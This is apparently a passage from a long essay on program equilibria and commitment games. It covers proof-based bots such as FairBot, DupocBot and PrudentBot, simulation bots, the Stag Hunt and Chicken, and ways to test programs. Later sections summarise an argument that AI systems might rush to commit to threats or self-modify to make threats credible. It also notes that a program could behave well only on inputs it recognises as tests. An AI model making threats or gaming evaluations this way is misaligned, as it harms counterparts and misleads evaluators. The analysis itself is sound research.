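Researchers usually present this result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it also works with Stag in place of Cooperate. The two FairBots don't need identical code, as long as each can find a proof that the other plays Stag.

### What FairBot changes in the Stag Hunt

The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column, using the main Stag Hunt payoffs.

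| | Constant Stag | Constant Hare | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant Stag** | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Constant Hare** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **FairBot** | 4 | 3 | 4 |

FairBot never earns less than constant Hare, and it earns more against two of the three programs, constant Stag and FairBot. A player choosing among the three should therefore prefer FairBot to constant Hare if there is any chance that its partner will submit one of those two. Without code-reading, a player had to be 75% sure that its partner would hunt stag before doing so itself.

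In the main table, FairBot also does at least as well as constant Hare against every other program. FairBot hunts stag only if it finds a proof that its partner will too, so it gets either 4 or 3, while constant Hare always gets 3. The guarantee is weaker in Aumann's table (9/0/8/7), where a hare hunter does better if its partner hunts stag. Against a program that hunted stag only when paired with constant Hare, constant Hare would get 8 and FairBot 7.

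Code-reading removes the risk of hunting stag, but it doesn't remove the Hare equilibrium. If both players submit programs that always play Hare, neither can gain by switching, because a program that ignores its partner's code can't respond to the change. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove more generally that every equilibrium of the base game in which neither player randomises survives as a pair of constant programs.

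But the Hare equilibrium is much less stable than before. In the base game, a player who switches to Stag while the other plays Hare drops from 3 to 0. In the program game, a player can switch to FairBot and still get 3, and its partner can then gain a point by switching to FairBot too.

In an evolutionary version of the game, programs meet at random and those with higher scores become more common. If all the programs are constant, Hare takes over unless more than 75% of the population starts as constant Stag. If there are any FairBots, their share grows relative to constant Hare's until constant Hare dies out. This growth may be slow at first, because when 1% of programs are FairBots and the rest are constant Hare, FairBots average 3.01 points and constant Hare averages 3.

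### When the order of the search decides

FairBot looks only for a proof that its opponent will make one particular move. A best-responder tries to deduce which move its opponent will make and plays the best reply, or a default equilibrium move if it can't deduce anything. The best-responder always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt it tries to match its partner, and the outcome can depend on which proof it looks for first.

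Suppose two best-responders each look first for a proof that the other hunts stag, and hunt stag if they find one. They look for a proof that the other hunts hare only if the first search fails. A proof that both hunt stag would make both hunt stag, so by Löb's theorem, as with FairBot, both hunt stag and each gets 4.

If both programs instead look for a proof of Hare first, a proof that both hunt hare would make them do so. By the same theorem, such a proof exists, so both hunt hare and each gets 3. Both kinds of program play the best reply to what they have proved about the partner, and neither ever uses its default move.

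If a stag-first program meets a hare-first one and their searches have no limit, neither finds a proof. To prove that the hare-first program hunts stag, the system would have to prove that this program's first search finds nothing. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, so proving that one statement has no proof would also prove the system's own consistency. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't do that. For the same reason, the system can't prove that the stag-first program hunts hare, and similar reasoning shows that the remaining searches fail too. Both programs therefore play their default moves. If the defaults are Hare, each program gets 3.

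A tester who reads a best-responder's code should therefore check both its default and the order of its searches. A program that looks for Stag first and defaults to Hare is safe and also cooperates with its copies. If it defaults to Stag instead, it can hunt stag alone when it fails to analyse its partner.

A program might instead try to prove what it would earn from each of its own moves. *Decision Theories* shows how this can go wrong with a game that has no opponent and pays $1 for move *a* and $10 for move *b*. In logic, a statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the program first proves that it will choose *a*, it can also prove "if I choose *b*, I get $0". It then chooses *a*, which makes the statement true. In the Stag Hunt, such a program could prove that it would get nothing from hunting stag, and so hunt hare even with a partner that always hunts stag.

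Experts can miss this trap. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and state that it cooperates with a constant cooperator. But Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against everybody if it can search through long enough proofs. A proof that the program defects shows that "I cooperate" is false, which makes the whole statement true, so the program defects.

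### Imitating a simpler program

A program can avoid the trap by reasoning about how its opponent would treat a simpler program. *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory*, the third part of orthonormal's 2012 series on LessWrong, develops this idea in stages. The first stage's program, called "Not Quite Timeless Decision Theory", works out how the opponent would respond to a program that always makes the same move, for each available move. It then imitates whichever of these programs would earn the most.

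Suppose two of these programs play the main Stag Hunt. Each follows its partner's calculation to predict how the partner would treat constant Stag and constant Hare. Against constant Stag, which always hunts stag, the partner would get 4 from Stag and 3 from Hare, so it would hunt stag. Against constant Hare, the partner would get 0 from Stag and 3 from Hare, so it would hunt hare. Each program therefore calculates that constant Stag would earn it 4 and constant Hare would earn it 3, so both hunt stag. The programs only need to be able to deduce how the partner treats two very simple programs, without Löb's theorem or a default move.

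The same program defects against itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its partner would defect against both constant programs, so constant Cooperate would earn 0 and constant Defect would earn 1. In Chicken, its partner would yield to constant Defect and defect against constant Cooperate. Defect therefore seems to earn 7 points, so both programs choose it and each loses 7.

These results match those for the unconditional commitments in the earlier table. The program works out what it would earn by visibly committing to each move before its partner chooses, then plays the move that earns the most, even though its partner is doing the same. This is harmless in the Stag Hunt because both players want the same outcome, but in Chicken neither player swerves and both get their worst result.

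The Stag Hunt result also requires a partner that makes the same move against the program as against constant Stag. A partner that hunted stag only with constant Stag, and hare with everyone else, would leave the program with a payoff of 0. Orthonormal therefore adds a "sanity check", in which the program tries to deduce how the opponent will respond to it. If the check fails, the program plays a default equilibrium move.

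The last version also considers conditional rules, such as "cooperate if I deduce that you cooperate, and otherwise defect". Orthonormal describes these rules as deals that the program offers its opponent, and argues that two copies of this version cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument uses Löb's theorem, because each copy's check passes only if the other's does. Orthonormal regards this as an instance of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

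The post opens with a warning that its main result is flawed as written but can be fixed. One gap, described in a footnote, is that the check might not find a proof even if one exists. A program may miss the proof if it stops searching too early, but without a limit on the search it may never make a move. The argument for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore best read as a sketch. The Stag Hunt calculation for the first version doesn't use the proof check.

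### Programs that have to stop searching

A real program can't search for a proof forever. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. If the system can prove, for every sufficiently large limit, that a proof of S within the limit would make S true, then S has a proof within the limit, as long as the limit is large enough.

Critch and colleagues apply this theorem to two programs that search through all proofs of up to *k* characters: DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which is a limited FairBot, and CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"). Even against a program that always defects, CupodBot's choice depends on the limit. It cooperates when *k* is 10, because the proof of defection is too long to fit, but when *k* is a billion it finds the proof and defects.

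When *k* is large, two DupocBots cooperate with each other and two CupodBots defect, although most people would expect the CupodBots to be the more cooperative pair. A proof that both DupocBots cooperate would make them cooperate, and the limited version of Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. The same reasoning applies to the CupodBots, except that the proof is that both defect, which makes them defect.

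It was harder to determine what DupocBot does against CupodBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. But Critch and colleagues pointed out that the symmetry might fail, because swapping the moves in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker.

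Duclaux and colleagues settled the question by specifying a proof system in which swapping Cooperate and Defect throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image therefore always make opposite moves against each other, and the conjecture is true in this system for every *k*.

In the main Stag Hunt, with Stag for Cooperate and a large *k*, the payoffs to the program in each row are:

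| | Constant Stag | Constant Hare | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

CupodBot hunts stag alone when it meets DupocBot, which hunts hare because it has failed to prove that CupodBot would cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DupocBot would gain from this, getting 7 instead of 4. Here it gets 3, when both players would have got 4 by hunting stag together. A tester who saw only this match might wrongly conclude that DupocBot is selfish.

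Duclaux and colleagues also formalised the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Because Lean checks the proofs, readers don't need to trust the agents, but they still need to check that the definitions describe the intended programs.

Some match-ups remain unresolved because one program would have to prove that another's proof search fails. An important case is PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a constant defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second condition lets PrudentBot exploit a constant cooperator. In the Stag Hunt, it makes PrudentBot hunt hare with a partner that always hunts stag, so PrudentBot scores one point less than it would by hunting stag and its partner scores 0.

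When PrudentBot meets DupocBot, it has to prove that DupocBot defects against a constant defector. DupocBot does defect, because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. But a proof that a search fails may be longer than the search limit, and nobody knows how much longer. If the proof fits within the limit, PrudentBot and DupocBot cooperate with each other, and so do two PrudentBots; otherwise, both pairs defect. The unlimited version of PrudentBot avoids this problem by doing its extra check in a stronger proof system.

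Even when a suitable proof exists, finding it could take too long. A program that tries every string in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues suggest trying likely proofs first. For two DupocBots, the search could begin with the known proof that they cooperate and finish in a fraction of a second. The order of the search doesn't affect their moves, because DupocBot looks for a proof of only one statement.

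### Seeing only part of the code

A partner may know only which company built a program, or be able to test the program without seeing how it works. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing. A program cooperates if it assigns a total probability of at least *α* to opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them with certainty. A higher *α* makes the program more cautious.

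Eight programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 to a lone defector and −1 to a lone cooperator. With full access to the code, every simulated population evolved to full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. This result assumes that the proofs about failed searches don't fit within the limit. When they were assumed to fit, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

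Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the percentage by which the available information reduced uncertainty about the opponent's identity. When *α* was 0.8 and the information was about how the programs behave, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When *α* was 0.5, the threshold was 14%, or 7% if the information was about similarities in the code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

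These thresholds come from one set of programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a tester shouldn't transfer them to the Stag Hunt. Another of the paper's theorems helps explain why. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. Then, leaving aside players who randomise over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the base game. These are only mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but both mutual Stag and mutual Hare in the Stag Hunt. Cooperation in the Stag Hunt therefore doesn't need transparency to be stable, although transparency can make it safer to attempt.

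The Stag Hunt also gives *α* a natural value. A program that maximises its expected points should set *α* to the threshold p*, which is 0.75 in the main table. Unlike FairBot, such a program can hunt stag alone, because its opponent may hunt hare, though this is unlikely.

When a program can only test its opponent on some inputs, an opponent that recognizes those inputs can behave well on them and differently on others. Test results are therefore reliable evidence only if the opponent can't distinguish the test from the real game.

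### Running the partner's program

Proofs are of little use if the partner is a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. A program can instead simulate its partner. But if two programs simply simulate each other, neither finishes, because each simulation starts another.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. His grounded version of FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations that ends when a program cooperates immediately. The chain contains 1/*ε* programs on average, counting the one that started it. Every earlier program in the chain copies that final move, so both players always cooperate.

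With this method, the grounded bot in the main Stag Hunt sometimes hunts stag beside a constant hare hunter, so it gets 3(1 − *ε*) on average against that partner instead of 3. If all possible partners are either constant Hare or other grounded bots, the grounded bot does better than constant Hare when the chance of meeting another grounded bot is above 3*ε*/(1 + 3*ε*).

| *ε* | Average length of chain | Payoff against constant Hare | Chance of a grounded partner needed |
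|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 2.70 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.85 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.97 | 3% |

A smaller *ε* makes the program safer but takes more computation. Even an *ε* of 0.10 requires much less confidence than the 75% needed without simulation.

The immediate move matters as much as the order of the proof search did for best-responders. If both programs hunt hare when they stop the chain, every program above copies that move, so both always hunt hare. If one program hunts stag when it stops the chain and the other hunts hare, each hunts stag about half the time. With *ε* at 0.05, they average about 2.5 points each, less than either would get from always hunting hare.

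With more than two players, the number of simulations in Oesterheld's method can keep growing. A program that simulates each of two opponents with probability 1 − *ε* starts 2 − 2*ε* new simulations on average, so the number tends to grow unless *ε* is at least one half. Simulating one opponent chosen at random avoids this, but Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game where that fails. One player has to punish whoever defected first, but it can't tell from a single simulation whether the defector was only punishing another player.

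The random choice works better in a three-player Stag Hunt, because hunting hare is the right response whoever caused the problem. When two grounded bots with *ε* at 0.05 play with one constant hare hunter, each bot hunts stag only about 10% of the time. The random choice works less well in larger groups, because each bot is less likely to pick the hare hunter. With nine bots and one hare hunter, each bot hunts stag about 32% of the time and loses almost a point on average.

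Cooper and colleagues' own solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many levels of simulation to run, and passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates so that they run fewer levels. Simulation can then achieve any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets more than its minimax payoff. The basic version is certain to finish, but its expected running time is infinite when *ε* is small. Without shared random numbers, programs based on simulation can't achieve all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem.

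Kovařík and colleagues study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other before choosing a move. They find that this can benefit both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player, but that in some games it leaves both worse off.

In the main Stag Hunt, a player gets 4 points for hunting stag with a partner who does the same, and 3 for hunting hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability *r*, a player that can simulate the partner's move before choosing its own expects 3 + *r* points. Without the simulation, it expects the larger of 3 and 4*r*. The simulation is worth at most 0.75 points, when *r* is 0.75, and nothing when the partner is certain to make either move. A player that is sure its partner will hunt stag won't give up points to check, but the partner still has no reason to switch to hare, since it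 would get 3 points instead of 4.

### Beyond cooperation and defection

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, meaning their moves depend only on what they can prove about how the other programs would act against them or against simpler modal agents. Most research on modal agents concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, but *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* extends the definition to other games.

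In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Players can choose a modal agent at random, but the agent itself doesn't randomise. For any finite list of modal agents, another modal agent beats every agent on the list. A player can therefore reply to any random choice of agents with one that wins almost every time. The other player could do the same, so there is no equilibrium.

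Letting the agents themselves randomise solves this problem, since they can then play heads and tails with equal probability. With this change, every finite game has an equilibrium among modal agents, because they can ignore each other and play an equilibrium of the base game. This guarantee is modest, since two programs that always hunt hare satisfy it in the Stag Hunt.

Modal agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. One player chooses at random which of several agents to submit, and the other player's agent identifies that agent and chooses its move accordingly. In a game like Chicken, the players could use this to decide at random who yields. This isn't always an equilibrium, because a player may gain by submitting an agent that never yields.

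The post leaves open whether every game has an equilibrium among randomising modal agents such that no other outcome is better for both players. In the Stag Hunt, two FairBots form such an equilibrium, because no outcome gives either player more than 4.

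## When both players try to commit first

The leader in a commitment game gains because the other player can still respond. If both players can bind themselves at the same time, neither knows whether it is leading. In the Stag Hunt, players who both commit to Stag still get 4 points each, as they would if one had led and the other had followed, but in Chicken each player loses 7 points if both commit to Defect.

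### Binding or waiting in the Stag Hunt

Suppose each player in the main Stag Hunt (4/0/3/3) can bind itself to Stag, bind itself to Hare, or wait. A player that waits sees whether its partner is bound and, if so, plays the best reply. If both wait, each plays a default move it chose beforehand. The table gives the points for the player choosing the row.

| | Partner binds to Stag | Partner binds to Hare | Partner waits, default Stag | Partner waits, default Hare |
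|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bind to Stag** | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Bind to Hare** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Wait, default Stag** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **Wait, default Hare** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Binding to Hare gives 3 points in every column. Waiting with Hare as the default never gives less, and gives 4 if the partner has bound itself to Stag, so a player has no reason to bind itself to Hare. If the partner reasons the same way, the second column drops out, and binding to Stag then gives 4 whatever the partner does. A program that works this out can bind itself to Stag without trusting its partner to hunt stag, as long as it expects that the partner won't bind itself to Hare for no gain.

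The argument depends on hare being safe. Van Damme and Hurkens analysed a game in which neither move is safe: two players get 2 each for matching on one move, 1 each for matching on the other, and nothing if they fail to match. Committing immediately to the move worth 1 can make sense in this game, because two players who wait may fail to match. The outcome in which both players commit to that move immediately passes several standard tests for ruling out implausible equilibria.

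A small payoff penalty for committing also favours Stag. In *Coordinating by Not Committing*, Dutta and Ishii (2013) let both players give up moves over several rounds, with a small penalty each time. Players can also give up the ability to commit later. For Stag Hunts without tied payoffs, such as Aumann's table (9/0/8/7), Dutta and Ishii prove that both players hunt stag as long as neither randomises in the commitment rounds.

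A player whose partner is bound to Hare would hunt hare anyway, so it has no reason to pay the small charge to bind itself to Hare too. If both players were going to hunt hare without commitments, either could do better by paying the charge and binding itself to Stag. A player that declines to do this shows that it already expects stag, so the players can hunt stag together without anyone committing.

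### Chicken as a test of restraint

Without a commitment stage, Chicken has an equilibrium in which both players randomise. If the opponent defects with probability *d*, cooperating earns 4(1 − *d*) on average and defecting earns 7(1 − *d*) − 7*d*. These are equal when *d* = 0.3, so in equilibrium the players crash 9% of the time and average 2.8 points each. If only one player can commit, that player gets 7.

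In this version of the game, both players simultaneously decide whether to wait or bind themselves to Defect. If only one is bound, the other yields. If both wait, we assume they play the randomising equilibrium.

| | Opponent binds to Defect | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Bind to Defect** | −7, −7 | 7, 0 |
| **Wait** | 0, 7 | 2.8, 2.8 |

If the opponent binds itself with probability *b*, binding earns 7(1 − *b*) − 7*b* and waiting earns 2.8(1 − *b*). These are equal when *b* = 0.375. Each player then averages 1.75 points, and they crash about 18% of the time, including crashes after both have waited. A player benefits from being able to commit when the opponent can't, but in this equilibrium both players would do better if neither could.

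A program that always binds itself to Stag gets 4 points in the Stag Hunt even when it meets a copy of itself, so the game can't reveal a habit of committing too readily. Chicken is a better test because a program that always binds itself to Defect loses 7 points against a copy. To avoid that loss, it has to give up a chance to gain 7 points and risk getting nothing if its opponent is less restrained.

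### When players choose their own timing

Economists have mostly studied this problem with firms. Hamilton and Slutsky proposed the standard model, the action commitment game, in 1990. Each firm chooses its output in one of two periods, and a firm that waits sees what the other did in the first. In the earlier example with two firms, the leader produces 6 units and earns 18, twice what the follower earns. If both try to lead with 6 units, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Either firm can be the leader in equilibrium, and because the game is symmetric, there is no reason to expect one rather than the other.

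Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, broke the tie by giving one firm lower costs. Suppose that firm A still produces for free but firm B pays 1 for each unit. If each can only wait or commit to its best output as a leader, their profits are:

| | Leads alone | Both wait | Follows | Both lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (no cost)** | 21.1 | 18.8 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| **B (cost of 1)** | 12.5 | 11.1 | 5.1 | −2.5 |

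If B waits, A gains 2.3 by leading. If B leads, A gets 9 less by leading than by following. A should therefore lead if it thinks the chance of B leading is below 21%. By the same calculation, B should lead only if it thinks the chance of A leading is below 16%. Leading is less risky for A than for B, and a general form of risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which A leads. Van Damme and Hurkens prove that this also holds when the firms can commit to any output.

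Real players may differ in how many steps they think ahead. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) modelled such players in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*. When the average number of steps is realistic, their model rules out the equilibria with a full leader and follower. Firms may instead produce the simultaneous-move quantities, sometimes after a delay, or one may commit early to an output between the simultaneous-move quantity and the full leader's.

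Hamilton and Slutsky also studied a version in which players first choose when to move and learn each other's timing before they choose a move. Chicken is less dangerous in this version. A player that chooses the early period gets 7 if the opponent chose the late one, and otherwise plays ordinary Chicken for an average of 2.8. A player that chooses the late period gets 0 if the opponent chose the early one, and otherwise averages 2.8. Both should therefore choose early, which gives them an average of 2.8 points instead of 1.75.

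Theory predicts the same rush to be early in the duopoly, but Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, found that a substantial proportion of their subjects chose the second period. Amir (1995), in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games*, used a counterexample to show that theory can't predict timing just from whether each player's best reply rises or falls with the other's action. One also has to know whether each player gains or loses when the other's action increases.

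In Caruana and Einav's model, no player has a special right to go first. Players can change their minds as often as they like, but each change carries a switching cost. With two players and two possible actions each, backward induction gives a single equilibrium, which doesn't depend on the order of moves. Which player ends up committed depends on the payoffs and the switching costs.

### Bargaining with incompatible demands

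In Schelling's example of the house sale, the buyer and seller can both commit. If the buyer commits to paying no more than $205,000 and the seller commits to accepting no less than $245,000, there is no sale, although both wanted one. Vincent Crawford modelled this kind of failure in 1982, and Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen returned to it in 2008.

In the 2008 model, the amount of conflict depends on whether attempts to commit can fail. In a simplified version, two players divide 10 points, and each can try to commit to taking everything. If only one attempt works, that player gets all 10. If neither works, they split the points equally, and if both work, they get nothing.

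Suppose attempts to commit work 90% of the time. A player whose opponent tries to commit averages 0.95 points by trying too and 0.5 by not trying. If the opponent doesn't try, the averages are 9.5 and 5. Trying is better in both cases, so both players try, and 81% of the time they both end up with nothing.

If attempts to commit always succeed, a player whose opponent tries to commit gets nothing whether or not it tries too. If trying also slightly lowers its payoff, the player would rather concede, so one side can get everything without conflict. The 2008 model also has an outcome with frequent conflict in this case. A tester who wants to reduce clashes therefore can't assume that a slightly unreliable commitment device is safer than a perfect one.

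People can avoid the trap when there is an obvious compromise. In an experiment reported in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of subjects divided 12 euros. One player proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could commit to a minimum share beforehand, self-interested responders should have demanded 10 euros, but most asked for about half. When both players could commit, responders' demands were even closer to half, and proposers also committed to an equal split. In late rounds, players lost almost no money to disagreement in either version, but they still lost money to rejections in the game without commitments.

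This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to Chicken. A player whose opponent insists on half the money does best to ask for the other half. In Chicken, a player whose opponent is committed to cooperating does best to defect, so a shared sense of what is obvious is not enough to secure the fair outcome.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, found that when commitments can wear off, players begin with incompatible demands and hold out until one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms become. *Preemption or Wait and See?* considers players who can make demands before they know how much there is to share. An early demand can prevent a deal if the amount turns out to be small. But if the uncertainty is small enough, committing early is better whatever the other player does.

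### The player that predicts too well

A player can become the follower simply because its opponent knows it predicts well. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. A human and a computer agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly, and the human knows this.

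The human reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, because any larger number would leave it with nothing. He writes 9 and gets $9, and the agent gets $1. The human can't simulate the agent and hasn't bound himself to his choice, but the agent treats its prediction of that choice as settled and responds to it, as a follower responds to a leader.

The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. In a smaller version, each player writes 1 or 2, and both get nothing if the total is more than 3. Writing 1 always earns $1. Writing 2 earns $2 if the opponent foresees it and writes 1, so it is the better choice when the opponent predicts correctly more than half the time. A commenter compares the human's position to that of a rock on the accelerator pedal in Chicken, which would beat any intelligent driver.

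The agent could instead adopt a policy of always writing 9. This helps only if the human finds out before choosing, since otherwise both write 9 and get nothing. It may also be unclear which player is the predictor. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a related problem in which one side has more computing power and the other reasons from stronger axioms, which gives each its own kind of predictive power.

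In the Stag Hunt, being good at prediction doesn't hurt a program. If its partner knows the program will foresee the partner's move, the partner does best to hunt stag, and the program then hunts stag too. If a program does worse in Chicken when the other player knows it can predict, but does no worse in the Stag Hunt under the same condition, the cause is probably this follower's disadvantage.

### Commitment races

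Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could face the same problem with far more at stake. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent makes a threat if it expects the victim to give in, and gives in to a credible threat unless doing so would invite too many more threats. Each agent therefore wants to bind itself before the other does. "Before" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order.

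The incentive to commit first conflicts with the benefit of thinking longer. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit early to punishing bullying but disagree about which demands are reasonable. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each player's gain proportional to the most that player could have gained.

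The rules can give different answers even in simple cases. Suppose that two players have 10 points to share, but the first can use at most 4. The Nash solution gives them 4 and 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the points in proportion to the most each player could get, 4 and 10, so it gives them about 2.9 and 7.1. If the first player insists on the Nash share and the second on the Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their demands total about 11.1 points, roughly one more than is available, and they lose all 10.

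One objection is that intelligent agents would see such a disaster coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early would make them choose before they had thought enough. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are rare among people. He replies that an AI system can bind itself by changing its own code, may be more easily believed, and may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He adds that people do sometimes fight at great cost, especially under anarchy. A third objection is that a system foolish enough to rush into commitments would fall for many other silly arguments and be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it.

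The argument is more convincing about incentives than about what will happen. The Chicken calculation shows that the ability to commit can make two rational players worse off. But the race also depends on agents giving in to the commitments they learn about. An agent could adopt a policy of not rewarding exploitative commitments, and an opponent that expected this would have much less reason to hurry. However, such a policy is itself a commitment, and the opponent has to learn of it before committing. Kokotajlo himself says he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

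### Proposed remedies

One remedy is for the program to yield often enough to avoid most crashes, but not so often that an opponent gains by committing. In Chicken, an opponent that has bound itself to Defect gets 7 points if the program yields and loses 7 if it doesn't. If the program yields 78% of the time, the opponent averages 3.92, slightly less than the 4 it would get from mutual cooperation. An opponent that knows this, and can count on cooperation otherwise, has no reason to bind itself. The rule fails against an opponent that committed without knowing about it, because the program then loses an average of 1.54 points when it would have lost nothing by always yielding.

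*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally claimed that an agent could resist influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw in this proposal, but still thought it might keep a small overlap between demands, like the one in the bargaining example, from escalating into disaster.

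Another approach is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period. When the period ends, each player decides whether to confirm its commitment and can take into account what the others have done. This would let two players in Chicken discover that they are about to crash. It can also start a new race over the final decisions, so the rules for confirming and withdrawing need as much care as those for the original commitment stage.

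In one proposal for international climate agreements, each player submits a conditional commitment function, which states the most it will contribute for each amount the other contributes. A fixed procedure then finds the largest contributions that satisfy both functions. Suppose one country offers to match the other's emissions cuts up to 8 units, and the other offers to match up to 6. Cuts of zero would satisfy both offers, but the procedure selects 6 units each. If Hare counts as 0 and Stag as 1, and both players offer "Stag if you do", the same procedure selects Stag for both without the proofs that FairBot needs.

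The procedure doesn't settle who should give more. If each country offers to cut half as much as the other, the only cuts that satisfy both functions are zero. A player may also try to submit a lopsided function first, so the race to commit becomes a race to choose a function. In the version for programs that read each other's code, a program contributes nothing unless the other program is identical apart from its function, so it is nearly as brittle as CliqueBot.

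Safe Pareto improvements, proposed by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, make clashes less harmful without trying to prevent them. The people who deploy the programs change their instructions so that each side is certain to do at least as well as it would have under the original ones. In Chicken, they could replace Defect with a symbolic version that has the same payoffs, except that when both players use it, each loses 1 point instead of 7. If each program uses the symbolic move exactly when it would have defected, each player loses 6 fewer points in every crash and nothing else changes. For two programs that defect 30% of the time, the average payoff rises from 2.8 to 3.34.

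The danger is that the programs will respond to the lower penalty. If a crash loses each player only 1 point, players in the randomising equilibrium defect 75% of the time, crash 56% of the time, and average 1 point. The remedy therefore works only if the programs keep playing as if a crash lost them 7 points. Each side also needs a way to check that the other hasn't secretly made its program more aggressive.

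### Detecting a race

A tester can detect a race by changing who is able to commit and comparing the losses. In Chicken, the average payoffs per player, with the roles swapped half the time, should be:

| Who can bind itself to Defect | Players in equilibrium | Programs that always bind themselves |
|---|---|---|
| One player | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Both players | 1.75 | −7 |

The drop from the first row to the second is the number of points lost to the race. It is 1.75 for players in the randomising equilibrium and 10.5 for programs that always commit. The same comparison in the Stag Hunt should show no drop, because two programs that bind themselves to Stag get 4 each in either case. If scores fall there too, the programs probably have trouble with the commitment stage.

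A tester can learn more about a program's restraint by telling it how often members of a known pool bind themselves. If those who wait play the randomising equilibrium, a program that maximises its expected points should bind itself when the figure is 20% and wait when it is 60%. A program that binds itself in both cases is ignoring the risk of a clash. Checking whether one program binds itself 37.5% of the time can't show restraint, because binding and waiting earn the same expected points against an opponent that binds itself at that rate.

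Testing Kokotajlo's concern about haste requires a game with several steps. The tester can withhold the payoffs until the third of five steps and let the program bind itself at any step. In one version the opponent can't bind itself until the last step, and in the other it can from the start. If the program waits for the payoffs in the first version but commits before seeing them in the second, it is giving up information in order to commit first.

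## Choosing opponents and scoring the test

In Chicken, a program that always binds itself to Defect loses 7 points against a copy of itself and gains 7 against an opponent that waits. Its score depends as much on the opponent the tester picks as on the program. The test's result also depends on the choice of game and on how the tester turns points into a verdict.

### What makes a game a useful probe

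A game can distinguish two programs only if they make different moves in it. In the Prisoner's Delight from the opening section, each man prefers to row, whatever the other does, so a constant cooperator and a best-responder both row with every partner. Their moves therefore don't show which of them takes its partner into account.

The result should also stay the same when the tester changes details that don't affect the players' incentives. *Simulating Strategic Rationality* (Simpson, 2010) shows four payoff tables for the Prisoner's Dilemma that differ only in the order of the rows and columns. Simpson argues that counting them as different games would be like claiming that poker changes when every player moves one seat to the right. A tester can give a program all four versions of the Stag Hunt table. A program that always picks the top row will hunt stag in only two of them, but it might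 have looked cooperative if tested on a single table.

The imagined tournament in *Decision Theories*, introduced in the opening section, has ground rules that help with both requirements. Because payoffs depend only on outputs, a program can't earn points through its speed or style. Because programs keep no memories, a cooperative move can't be an investment in a reputation. The other rules concern the opponents and the prizes:

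- The organiser mixes in some known programs, such as one that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
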